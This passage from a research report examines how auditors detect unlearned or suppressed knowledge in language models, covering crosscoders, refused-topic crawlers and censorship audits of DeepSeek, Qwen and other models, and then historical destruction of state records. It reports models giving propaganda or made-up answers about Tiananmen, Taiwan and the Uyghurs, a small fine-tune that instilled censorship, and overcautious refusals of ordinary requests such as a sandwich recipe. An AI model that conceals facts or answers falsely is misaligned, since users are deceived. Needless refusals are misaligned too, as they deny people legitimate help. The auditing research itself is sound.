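Zhong and Raghunathan tried this method on three models, each of which had unlearned a different subject. It flagged 36% of questions about Harry Potter, 91% of those about hazardous knowledge and 95% of those about harmful content. The auditor doesn't have to list suspected topics in advance, but somebody has to ask about a massacre before the method can flag it. Zhong and Raghunathan also partly restored the dangerous knowledge in a model unlearned with RMU by changing activations along the same directions.

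All of these comparisons work best with an earlier version of the same model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared unrelated models instead. A *crosscoder* learns a large set of features, which are directions in activation space that often correspond to recognizable concepts, and uses them to reconstruct the activations of two models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some features for model A, some for model B, and let both share the rest. Leaving out an auxiliary term, training minimizes

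L = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖²

where x_A and x_B are the real activations. The reconstruction x̂_A may use only A's own features and the shared ones, and x̂_B only B's own and the shared ones. A concept that both models represent in the same way tends to end up in the shared set, while one that only A represents that way has to go in A's own set.

A comparison of Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B revealed a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the CCP feature made it produce propaganda, and reversing the feature made its answer more truthful, so at least some of the knowledge was still in the weights. A second comparison revealed a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. Strengthening that feature made the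 model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

The researchers had expected the political features from earlier research, but not the copyright feature, which is therefore better evidence that the method can find things nobody is looking for. The method needs both models' activations on a lot of text, in this case 100 million tokens. Most of the features it assigned to one model had no meaningful effect on behavior. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only four.

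A crosscoder is probably better at detecting active censorship than missing knowledge. If Qwen lacked any knowledge of a massacre, the only sign might be a feature found in Llama but not in Qwen. Even that would be weak evidence, since Jiralerspong and Bricken warn that a feature found in only one model doesn't mean the other lacks the concept.

### A crawler for refused topics

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a crawler that finds topics a model refuses to discuss, without a second model or a list of suspected topics. The crawler writes the first words of the model's answer, such as the beginning of a list of forbidden topics, and lets the model continue. It removes duplicates, then tests each new topic by having the model write six requests about it and try to answer them. If the model refuses at least half of them, the crawler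 records the topic and uses it as a starting point to find others.

They tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, whose public training data cover 36 kinds of request that the model should refuse. They report that the crawler found 31 within 1,000 prompts, although their breakdown by category adds up to 30. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28, so the crawler seems to add little for this model. But on DeepSeek-R1-70B, the crawler found politically sensitive topics that direct questions missed.

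The auditor must be able to write the start of the model's answer, which is possible with downloaded weights but not through many companies' interfaces. The crawler also finds only refusals, so it would miss a model that smoothly describes a riot or knows nothing about the shooting.

| Tool | Access | Earlier model needed? | List of suspects needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning-trace classifier | Answers or activations | Yes, or a similar model for practice | No |
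| Forget-set membership test | Weights | No | Yes |
| Edit detector | Activations or probabilities | Original model for practice | Yes |
| Comparison of answers | Answers of two models | For finding later changes | No |
| Comparison of activations or weights | Weights of both models | Yes | No |
| Crosscoder | Activations of both models | No, another model will do | No |
| Refused-topic crawler | Control over the start of an answer | No | No |

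### Why most flags may be wrong

An auditor without a suspect might test every major event, person and technology in an encyclopedia. Suppose there are 10,000 topics, the developer has erased 20 of them, and the test detects 99% of erased topics while raising a false alarm on 1% of the others. It will correctly flag 20 × 0.99 = 19.8 topics and wrongly flag 9,980 × 0.01 = 99.8. The share of flags that are right is

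19.8 / (19.8 + 99.8) ≈ 17%

For 90% of the flags to be correct, the auditor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.02%. The 99% that Deepak and colleagues report doesn't establish such a rate, because their test picks one question from a list that always contains the target.

Detectors for other concepts also score worse when the concept is rare. Zhong and Raghunathan cite an experiment in which two methods had F1 scores of about 0.70 when half of the examples contained the concept. When 1% did, the scores fell to 0.24 and 0.04. Erased topics are even rarer in the encyclopedia example, at 0.2% of all topics.

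A list of 120 topics is still far easier to check than 10,000. If a second test had the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first test's, using it on those 120 would leave about 20 correct flags and one wrong one. The errors might well be related, though, because a topic the model barely learned could produce a wrong flag in both tests. If 17 of the 20 erased topics were weapons and three were massacres, only about 2.5% of the original 120 flags would point to the erasure of history.

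### When there is no earlier model

Most of these tests can't detect data filtering, because even the first version of the model was trained without text about the massacre. There is no earlier version containing the knowledge to compare it with, no steep rise in the loss where unlearning took place, and no edited fact with a suspiciously high probability.

An auditor can learn a great deal about what was removed from a model by comparing it with an earlier version. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts deleted data by comparing a model's output probabilities before and after the developer retrained it from scratch without that data. If the developer filtered the data from the start, the auditor has only the filtered model. The developer may have trained an unfiltered version for research, but it has no reason to publish that version if it wants to hide the filtering.

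The auditor could instead test whether a particular document, such as the commission's report on the village shooting, was in the training data. In *Neural Breadcrumbs*, Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) note that recent studies found such tests only slightly better than guessing on large language models, and propose using internal signals. Mou and colleagues explain that the task is hard because developers typically train on trillions of words only once, whereas unlearning makes many passes over a small forget set.

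Munis, Sabato and colleagues have built a classifier meant to sort data into retained, forgotten and never seen, which is close to what the auditor wants. But even a correct result of "never seen" wouldn't show why the model never saw the data. A filter may have removed it from the training set, censors may have removed it from the web, or it may be in a report that nobody ever scanned.

### From what to why

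With a good trace classifier, an auditor can tell that a model has probably been through unlearning. The auditor can sometimes use the other tools to find out what changed, given the right access and either a second model or a good list of suspected topics. None of these tools shows why the model was changed. Rager and colleagues say that their crawler can't distinguish refusals a developer intended from accidental ones, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether their features came from deliberate training.

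In the two comparisons, the copyright feature in GPT-OSS and the Communist Party feature in Qwen both got the highest possible score for belonging to only one model, and both control whether the model answers. A company might have a lawful reason to include the copyright feature, while the Communist Party feature keeps users from learning about the Tiananmen Square massacre. People can see this difference because they know about copyright and the massacre, but the score doesn't take that knowledge into account.

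The topics can still be good circumstantial evidence. If an auditor confirms that a model has lost knowledge of twenty events that all embarrass the same government, an accident in unlearning microbiology is an unlikely explanation. But inherited censorship could produce the same list, and a careful censor could hide one village shooting among forty weapons topics. The auditor would then need the developer's records to find out who asked to include the shooting, and on what grounds.

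## Political suppression observed in released models

An auditor who finds a suspicious gap in a model's knowledge of history rarely has a document that explains it. China is a partial exception because its government has published rules on what generative AI may produce, which researchers can compare with the models' answers.

### What Chinese rules ask of developers

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms "the nation's image" or undermines national unity. The same clause bans obscenity and the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred. Bomb-making instructions and an account of soldiers shooting demonstrators could therefore both be illegal under it, and a company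 could comply by treating them as a single category.

Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. Article 17 requires security assessments for services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people. Article 19 requires providers to explain the sources and labeling of their training data to inspectors, who must keep state and commercial secrets confidential. Some of the records an outside auditor would want may therefore exist, but these rules give only regulators a right to see them.

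The national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, adds detailed procedures. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped to draft it, and it took effect in November 2025. Before collecting training data from a source such as a website, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the source. It must also filter all the data it does use.

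Suppose a newspaper's website has 1,000 articles, and the company's checkers treat any account of a particular massacre as illegal. If 60 articles describe the massacre and the sample reflects that share, the company must leave out the whole site, including the 940 articles on other subjects. If only 40 describe it, the company may use the site but must filter out those 40. In both cases, the model is not trained on the site's accounts of the massacre.

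The standard also requires at least 90% of sampled output to be free of the listed risks. Services must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and must answer all others. The standard's American translators say it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter requirements, given the fierce competition among its AI companies.

There is some evidence of enforcement, though. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote the internet regulator's report on a 2025 campaign. According to the regulator, the company BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources", and other companies became better at blocking politically sensitive content.

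### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four of the models were Chinese, three were GPT models from OpenAI, and two were versions of Meta's Llama 2. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked, and events that censors had removed from Chinese social media. Most models received every question in 100 separate conversations. A program counted short answers with phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as refusals.

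When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers, which lacked the key parts of the correct answer. The rate was about 22% for DeepSeek, 8% for BaiChuan and 6–10% for the American models they included. BaiChuan's rate is low partly because it refused so often. If these rates are shares of all responses, including refusals, then about a fifth of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate, compared with about a third for DeepSeek.

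Some of these answers disputed the question. One model replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, such as an answer about internet censorship that described lawful management and never mentioned the Great Firewall. Others were made up, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu acknowledge that a model with little information about a subject can also make such mistakes, so a made-up answer alone doesn't show that anyone trained the model to deceive.

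They then tested some innocent explanations for the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models refused less in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap, which suggests that censored Chinese text was not the whole cause. The gap mostly disappeared on the 30 less sensitive questions. If the Chinese models were simply less capable or built for a different market, they should have refused those questions too.

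ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only Chinese model tested in a version released before the Interim Measures took effect. That fits the idea that regulation raised refusal rates, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might explain the difference. They stress that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. The study is also weak evidence about recent models, because seven of the nine it tested date from 2023.

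The restrictions can also affect nonpolitical questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

### Why audits of DeepSeek disagree

A model might refuse a question about a protest because the topic is politically sensitive or because the user asked how to make a weapon for the protest. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, tried to separate the two reasons. They first looked at an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of the prompts, and many were requests for something harmful. Counting every refusal as political would have greatly overestimated the censorship.

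Naseh and colleagues therefore built their own set of prompts. They collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, and discarded any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. They then kept only the questions that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 censored, which left 10,030 prompts in English.

Comparing refusals across companies and countries is the closest these audits come to testing the purpose of a refusal. If models from many companies and countries refuse a question, the reason is probably safety, but a refusal found only in one country's models needs further explanation. The test isn't conclusive, because a developer could be alone in worrying about a real hazard, and several governments could want the same event forgotten.

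In about 97% of the censored answers, R1 gave a stock statement favorable to China, and in the rest it refused. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it said that Taiwan had always been part of China. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censored answers.

Naseh and colleagues selected all 10,030 prompts because R1 censored them. To get a more useful censorship rate, they wrote 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics. On 86 of the topics, R1 censored more than 90% of the questions. The lowest rate was 67%, on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialization and collective farming.

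Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found a far lower rate in the same model. They asked R1, through DeepSeek's own online service, to comment in Chinese on 646 topics taken from censored articles. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could calculate

relevance = 100 × (topic terms in the answer) / (topic terms in the reasoning)

If the reasoning contains four of a topic's key terms and the answer contains one, the score is 25. DeepSeek returned an error message or a blank reply on twelve topics. Another 72 topics scored zero because their key terms appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. The table compares these results.

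| Audit | Questions | What counted as suppression | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | 145, in Chinese | Short answers with refusal phrases | 36% |
| Qiu and colleagues | 646, in Chinese | No answer, or none of the topic's key terms | 13% |
| Naseh and colleagues | 2,880 new ones, in English | Refusal or a stock statement | Over 90% on 86 of 96 topics |

Much of the difference probably comes from the definitions. A patriotic statement that names Taiwan counts as censorship for Naseh and colleagues, but Qiu and colleagues would give it a good relevance score. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's use of smaller models trained on R1's output. But Naseh and colleagues found that those models censored at most 0.3% of the prompts, and that the high rate came from R1 itself.

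History was among the most affected subjects in the audit by Qiu and colleagues. R1 suppressed roughly a quarter of the historical topics, though there were only 19. Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared V3's answer with R1's. Words such as "objective" and "transparency" often appeared only in V3's answer. This is weaker evidence, because two models will choose different words anyway and V3 has its own restrictions. V3 censored about 13% of the prompts that Naseh and colleagues collected.

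Other Chinese models can behave very differently. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts, most of them about the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. The count excludes stock statements and false answers, and the prompts were chosen to trigger R1, so it may understate QwQ's suppression. The version on Alibaba's website was much stricter than the downloadable one, apparently because the company had added another filter around the model. Someone who examined only the weights would not find that filter.

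Naseh and colleagues also tested how much training such suppression takes. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and trained a small Qwen model on them. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. Compared with a model trained on the ordinary examples alone, its score on a mathematics test fell from 84.6% to 81.2%, while its score on a science test rose from 41.9% to 43.4%. Such scores alone would give a buyer no reason to suspect censorship. However, the censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects, which might help an auditor notice it.

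### Facts that remain in the weights

A refusal doesn't show whether the model still has the information. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied this in two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They started with 960 questions on 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen protests, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong and the treatment of the Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim minority. Their main test used 90 of the 100 questions that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, so the results can't show how often Qwen3 is wrong about Chinese politics in general.

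The list of facts used to check the answers came from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, which answered every question 20 times. The list includes the more than 1,500 facts that appeared in at least three of its answers and that a different model confirmed.

The Qwen3 models frequently contradicted these facts but sometimes stated them correctly. For example, Qwen3 usually gave false answers about the Uyghurs but occasionally gave a truthful one. A model that had lost the information could answer correctly only by luck.

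Further training provided stronger evidence. The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, originally gave 26% of the reference facts over ten answers to each question. After the researchers trained it on material unrelated to the sensitive subjects, it gave 73%. The new training contained none of the facts, so the model must have learned them earlier and been suppressing them. This agrees with the model-diffing experiment in which reversing a single feature made Qwen more truthful about Tiananmen Square.

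The other 27% is harder to interpret because the model might still have been suppressing those facts, might never have learned them, or might have left them out as minor details.

The researchers also asked the models to judge whether their own earlier answers were false. The Qwen3 models did almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini when the answers were presented as if another model had written them. The best techniques also brought out many more correct facts from much larger models made by DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba, though none eliminated all false answers.

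However, people outside China have written at length about the 12 subjects. The result may not hold for a village shooting that appears in only one report, because a filter could have removed that report before training.

### State media in models made elsewhere

A government can also influence models it doesn't regulate, because developers everywhere train on text from the internet. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this influence in six studies, five of them on China.

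Researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese authorities, and about 199,000 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%.

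Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer who excluded official sites would still collect most of the text.

Developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized phrases from state media. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that the text was in their training data.

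Researchers trained Llama 2 further on three kinds of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar dates and subjects, and ordinary web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other documents had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

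Commercial models showed the pattern expected from this experiment. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, after both sets of answers were translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favorable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time. The difference also appeared when Waight and colleagues used questions from real people.

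The last study extends the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, models were more likely to portray the government favorably in that language than in English. This is the broadest evidence here about governments other than China's, but it is only a correlation, and people in those countries may write more favorably about their governments for several reasons, including fear.

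These studies measure how favorable an answer is, but a favorable answer about a government can still mention a massacre. Evidence about what censors delete is more closely linked to missing history. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, trained a classifier to distinguish, with 91% accuracy, Chinese text that had been through state censorship from text that had not. They used it to test the most popular language models and found signs of censorship bias in every one.

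Differences between languages don't always point to training data. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and only one in English, the opposite of what censored Chinese text would be expected to produce. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, suggests that developers deliberately aimed propaganda at English speakers. But the four-question gap could easily be chance, since an exact version of Ko's paired test gives a p-value of at least 0.125. To pass, an answer also had to acknowledge Taiwan's self-government, so the questions measure a political position more than knowledge of events.

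### Softened history across 45 countries

An auditor also needs to know how often models distort history when nobody is known to have asked them to. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) assembled 500 disputed events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote a factual account and a revisionist one that a government or political movement had promoted. They then asked models for 11 kinds of text about each event, including a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post. Three other models judged whether each response was closer to the factual account or the revisionist one.

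The test covered five medium-sized models from the United States, China and France. With neutral requests, the share of responses that weren't closer to the factual account ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B. Two models based on Alibaba's Qwen fell between them, at 13.9% and 21.4%. The Chinese models didn't stand out on this test, but the events covered many countries, so their results on China could be worse than their averages.

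Models endorsed the revisionist account outright in only 0.8–4.2% of the non-factual responses. More often they softened the event or left out its worst facts, for example by describing a genocide as population displacement during a conflict. Softening and omission made up 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's non-factual responses, or roughly 6% of all its responses.

In Ortu and colleagues' figures, false balance was more common than softening and omission among Grok-3-mini's non-factual responses, which contradicts their claim that softening and omission was the dominant failure in every model. They classed 44.7% of these responses as false balance, meaning that the model treated the two accounts as equally valid or presented opposing views without a conclusion. Softening and false balance together never exceeded 86.3% for any model, so softening made up at most 41.6% of Grok-3-mini's non-factual responses.

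Some of the failures look like ignorance. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, and officials concealed the disaster. When asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, without being told its name, the model invented a dam failure that killed hundreds of people. The label omits the real disaster, as Soviet officials did, but it is no evidence that anyone wanted the model to conceal it.

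Rates also varied by type of text. They were highest for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, while fact checks and textbook passages were among the most accurate. An auditor who asked only direct questions could therefore miss a lot of softening. When a request explicitly asked for the revisionist version, the models gave non-factual responses 81–97% of the time. Because the models were following the user's instructions, these responses are weak evidence of suppression by the developer.

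The results for individual countries should be treated with caution because seven countries supply 84% of the events, leaving about two each for the other 38 countries and regions. Iran has the highest rate, but that rate is based on one event. No professional historians took part, and Ortu and colleagues chose the events and wrote both accounts themselves. The three judges' majority verdict agreed with that of human raters 86% of the time, but in a sample of only 30 responses.

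Waight and colleagues also mention American developers who changed what their models produced. xAI acknowledged that a software change had steered Grok toward a particular political topic. Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after users publicized historically inaccurate ones. These cases show that developers outside China can alter political and historical output, on purpose or by mistake, but neither is evidence that a government ordered a company to hide an event. None of these studies repeats Pan and Xu's comparison for another country by testing models made under that country's rules against models made elsewhere.

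### No documented case of an unlearned event

None of these studies documents a released model whose developer used unlearning to remove knowledge of a historical event. The topic crawler's findings on DeepSeek don't either, because they concern refusals.

The Chinese rules don't fill this gap. For model training, the national standard recommends unlearning to remove backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. For unsafe content, it recommends fine-tuning on safety data and retesting with a bank of difficult questions. A company could meet those requirements by training a model not to discuss a massacre while leaving the information about it in the model.

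Developers may have had little reason to go further than suppression. It took only 30 examples in the Taiwan experiment, and it satisfies a regulator who tests the model by asking it questions. That could change if officials began to worry that researchers can recover suppressed facts from downloadable models.

These audits would also be unlikely to reveal unlearning. Pan and Xu would record the same false answer whether a model had lost a fact or was suppressing it. Casademunt and colleagues can identify only suppression because their method depends on recovering the facts.

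## Documented cases of states destroying or withdrawing records

Historians and official inquiries have documented several governments burning, hiding or withdrawing paper files, but nobody has yet documented a government having an event unlearned from a language model. The investigators tried to establish who ordered each removal, what reason they gave, what paperwork the removal left, which copies survived and how outsiders found out. They eventually saw orders, lists and sometimes the removed files themselves, evidence that an auditor of a language model can rarely see.

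### British colonial files

When a British colony approached independence, its officials had to decide which files to leave for the new government. The National Archives' *Foreign and Commonwealth Office and predecessors*, the catalog entry for the files that reached London, gives the rule that the Colonial Office sent out by telegram on May 3, 1961. Officials were not to hand over papers that might

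- embarrass the British government or other governments
- embarrass police, soldiers, public servants or others, such as informers
- compromise sources of intelligence
- be "used unethically" by ministers in the new government

The telegram's second item covers both an informer whose neighbors might kill him and a policeman who beat prisoners. An officer could burn either man's file under that item, so no one could tell from the official reason which kind of file it was.

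*Destroying and Doctoring the Empire's Past* (Hurst, 2025) describes how colonial officials burned files in India and Malaya, sank others in Lake Victoria and the South China Sea, removed embarrassing pages from some folders before handing them over, and shipped about 20,000 files to Britain. Many administrations let only white officials see or sort certain records. Historians call the whole effort Operation Legacy.

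The policy took more than a decade to settle. In *Displaced Archives in The National Archives of the United Kingdom*, Banton (2017) found that officials were much less sure of themselves when Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, became independent in 1948. One asked whether they were "entitled to do as we please with these records". Their legal adviser thought Ceylon's ministers could reasonably expect to see the relevant papers. Another official proposed leaving behind the papers the governor had received as head of the colony and taking those he had received as London's representative. Nobody could sort the papers that way, so the Colonial Office took all 464 volumes.

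By 1961 the Colonial Office had moved the review of records from its library and regional departments to its Intelligence and Security Department. The librarians had worried about what a new government would need and what historians might want, but the intelligence staff, who worked with the security service MI5, had other priorities. This change of reviewers probably mattered as much as the wording of the telegram.

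Some records of the destruction survive in the London files. But the Colonial Office seems to have destroyed its own policy files on Malaya and the Gold Coast (now Ghana), so it is unclear how the policy developed in the 1950s. Dawn's *How the British empire hid its past* quotes an official in Malaya who reported that five truckloads of papers went to the naval base in Singapore in 1957 to be discreetly destroyed.

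The shipped files sat for decades at Hanslope Park, a closed government site, while the British government denied having them. In June 2009, five elderly Kenyans sued over torture during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s, and their lawyers and expert witnesses pressed for the documents. The University of Cape Town (2015) credits an employee on the Foreign Office's Kenya desk with pushing the records staff until they found the files. The government admitted in 2011 that it had them.

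Anthony Cary, a former diplomat, then investigated why nobody had released the files. *FCO review on release of colonial records* (2011) quotes his findings. On his account, the files stayed hidden for years without anyone having to order a cover-up. Nobody had settled who owned them, so they were never cataloged, and the Foreign Office didn't search them when it received information requests in 2005 and 2006. Predecessors had assured staff that the files were unimportant, but Cary thought the more knowledgeable staff only half believed this and regarded the files as "a sort of guilty secret".

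In Hong Kong, by contrast, Hurst found no evidence of mass destruction before Britain handed the territory to China in 1997. Officials sent London microfiche copies of 27,000 files and about 5,500 secret originals, adding to some 55,000 files microfilmed since the 1950s. They left almost all the originals for the new government, under an agreement Britain and China signed in June 1997. The copies in Britain remain closed to the public, and London has promised to consult Beijing before opening any of them.

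### South African security records

*The Destruction of Records*, by South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, draws on far more evidence about orders and motives. The commission investigated human rights abuses under apartheid, the system of white rule that ended with the election of April 1994.

South African law normally required permission from the State Archives Service to destroy a government record. In 1978 the prime minister signed guidelines that let department heads destroy classified records without it. The archivists didn't learn of these guidelines until 1991, the year the press revealed that the National Intelligence Service had destroyed its recording of a 1989 meeting between Nelson Mandela and President P. W. Botha. When the archivists objected, government lawyers answered that "sensitive" records were by their nature not "archives", so the law on archives did not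 cover them. A second legal opinion added that the sound recording was not an archive because it had not been transcribed.

In June 1993 the Cabinet approved guidelines for destroying "state sensitive" records across the government. Their stated aim was to protect information that deserved protection, not to shield the state from "mere political embarrassment", and nobody was to use them to obstruct justice. But the intelligence service, whose internal rules were the starting point for the Cabinet's, told its own staff to destroy certain information or keep it where they could destroy it quickly, including anything that might embarrass the service, the government or a public figure. Its norms for judging sensitivity also covered evidence that the service had "violated the rights and freedom of individuals".

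The commission compared the Cabinet guidelines with the internal list and concluded that the main purpose of the destruction was to keep a new government from learning what the state had done to its opponents. Protecting sources was a secondary aim, though probably a sincere one. Someone who read only the guidelines would have classed the destruction as a security measure.

Over six to eight months in 1993, the intelligence service's headquarters destroyed about 44 tons of paper and microfilm. Its rules required a certificate each time, but staff seldom completed one. The prison department was much more careful. It had the archivists approve its filing systems, asked before destroying ordinary records and sent in the certificates. In July 1993, the government's Security Secretariat issued a circular recommending that departments destroy classified papers they had received from other departments.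 The prison department followed this advice, destroying a substantial volume of these papers and completing certificates for them too. The certificates were accurate and made the destruction easier to trace, but they are not evidence that it was justified.

A small directorate in the justice department received the same advice and ignored it. Its files on banned people and organizations survived in excellent condition.

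The security police had received a more thorough order in March 1992, which covered paper, microfilm, the computer database and any document that mentioned the destroyed records. Regional offices seem to have received it by word of mouth, and the commission never found out who issued it. Even so, eleven offices kept some operational records, and three kept lists of the files they had sent away for destruction. Investigators also found eleven backup tapes of the database, seven of them readable.

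Other papers survived because officials took them home. In 1997 the new intelligence agency found trunks of classified documents that Wouter Basson, the former head of the military's chemical and biological weapons program, had left with a former colleague. The documents dealt with the weapons program and with apparent hit squads. A safety reviewer would have good reason to restrict some of the papers that a prosecutor would want preserved.

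The public learned of the 1993 circular through a leak. Junior archivists wanted to respond to it but their director did not, so one of the archivists reportedly gave it to the press and then to Brian Currin, who ran Lawyers for Human Rights. Currin sued, and in September the government agreed to stop treating records as exempt from the archives law merely because they were classified. Within weeks, government lawyers issued another opinion that "sensitive" records were exempt.

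The destruction continued after apartheid ended. The new government's intelligence agency reviewed records inherited from the services of the former "homelands", territories that apartheid governments had set aside for Black South Africans. Its reviewers were supposed to keep whatever had operational or historical value. They estimated that they had kept about 5%, but the commission's investigators thought the share was far smaller and that the reviewers had in practice considered only security relevance. The agency was still destroying these records in November 1996, in defiance of two official bans.

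### The CIA's MKULTRA files

MKULTRA was a CIA program that researched drugs and other ways of controlling behavior. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, describes abuses during ordinary medical treatment and in prison hospitals, addiction clinics and juvenile detention centers. The CIA destroyed most of the program's files in January 1973.

Two and a half years later, the CIA could not say with certainty who had decided to destroy the records. An internal inquiry in 1975 found a memo by an official who said that the director, Richard Helms, had ordered the destruction shortly before leaving office, and that it went ahead "over my stated objections". In their summary, the investigators were more cautious, writing that Sidney Gottlieb, who had long run the program, "appears to have authorized" the destruction and that Helms "may have" told him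 to. They weren't sure whether it took place on January 30 or 31.

The files would have been incomplete even if nobody had destroyed them. In 1977 the CIA's director cited a 1963 inspector general's report, which found that staff made a practice of keeping no records of how they planned and approved tests. A historian who finds a gap may therefore be unable to tell whether someone destroyed a record or never wrote one.

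IBTimes UK's *What Was MK-Ultra?* links Helms's order to fear of exposure during the Watergate scandal. It also reports that about 20,000 pages survived because they were stored with financial records, and that they were found in 1977 after a freedom of information request. The CIA has long maintained that the rest are gone. IBTimes UK presents a CIA officer's testimony to a Senate committee in May 2026, given by James Erdman III, as a challenge to that position. A single press account is weak evidence that more files exist, but it illustrates that even an official admission of destruction can be hard to verify.

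### The withdrawals from the US National Archives

The best precedent for telling security removals from unjustified ones comes from records that an agency removed but did not destroy. In late 2005 the historian Matthew Aid noticed that declassified documents had disappeared from the open shelves of the US National Archives. According to the Center for Effective Government's *National Archives Reclassification Revealed* (2006), many contained nothing sensitive, some dated from the Second World War, and others held embarrassing details about the government. Aid complained to the archives and sent 15 examples. The History News Network reports that the head of the archives, Allen Weinstein, then halted the withdrawals until auditors could examine them.

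The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the US government's classification system, published its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* in 2006. The auditors found ten separate efforts to re-review records already open to the public, which had removed at least 25,315 of them. The CIA, the Air Force and other agencies generally argued that others had released their classified information without consulting them. The auditors agreed that this had often happened, especially in the 1990s.

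The auditors then read a sample of the withdrawn records. Under the president's order on classified information, a record can stay secret only if an official can identify or describe damage to national security that its release could reasonably be expected to cause. Nearly all of these records were more than 25 years old, so they had to meet a stricter standard. The auditors called a withdrawal appropriate if at least some of the information in the record clearly met the standard. They called it inappropriate if none did, or if the agency had made the record secret again without following the proper procedure. They called doubtful cases "questionable".

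| Who withdrew the records | Withdrawn | Sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, from State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library staff | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, after a researcher's collection appeared online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
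| All five | 22,053 | 1,353 | 64% | 12% | 24% |

The other 3,262 records came from withdrawals that the auditors did not sample.

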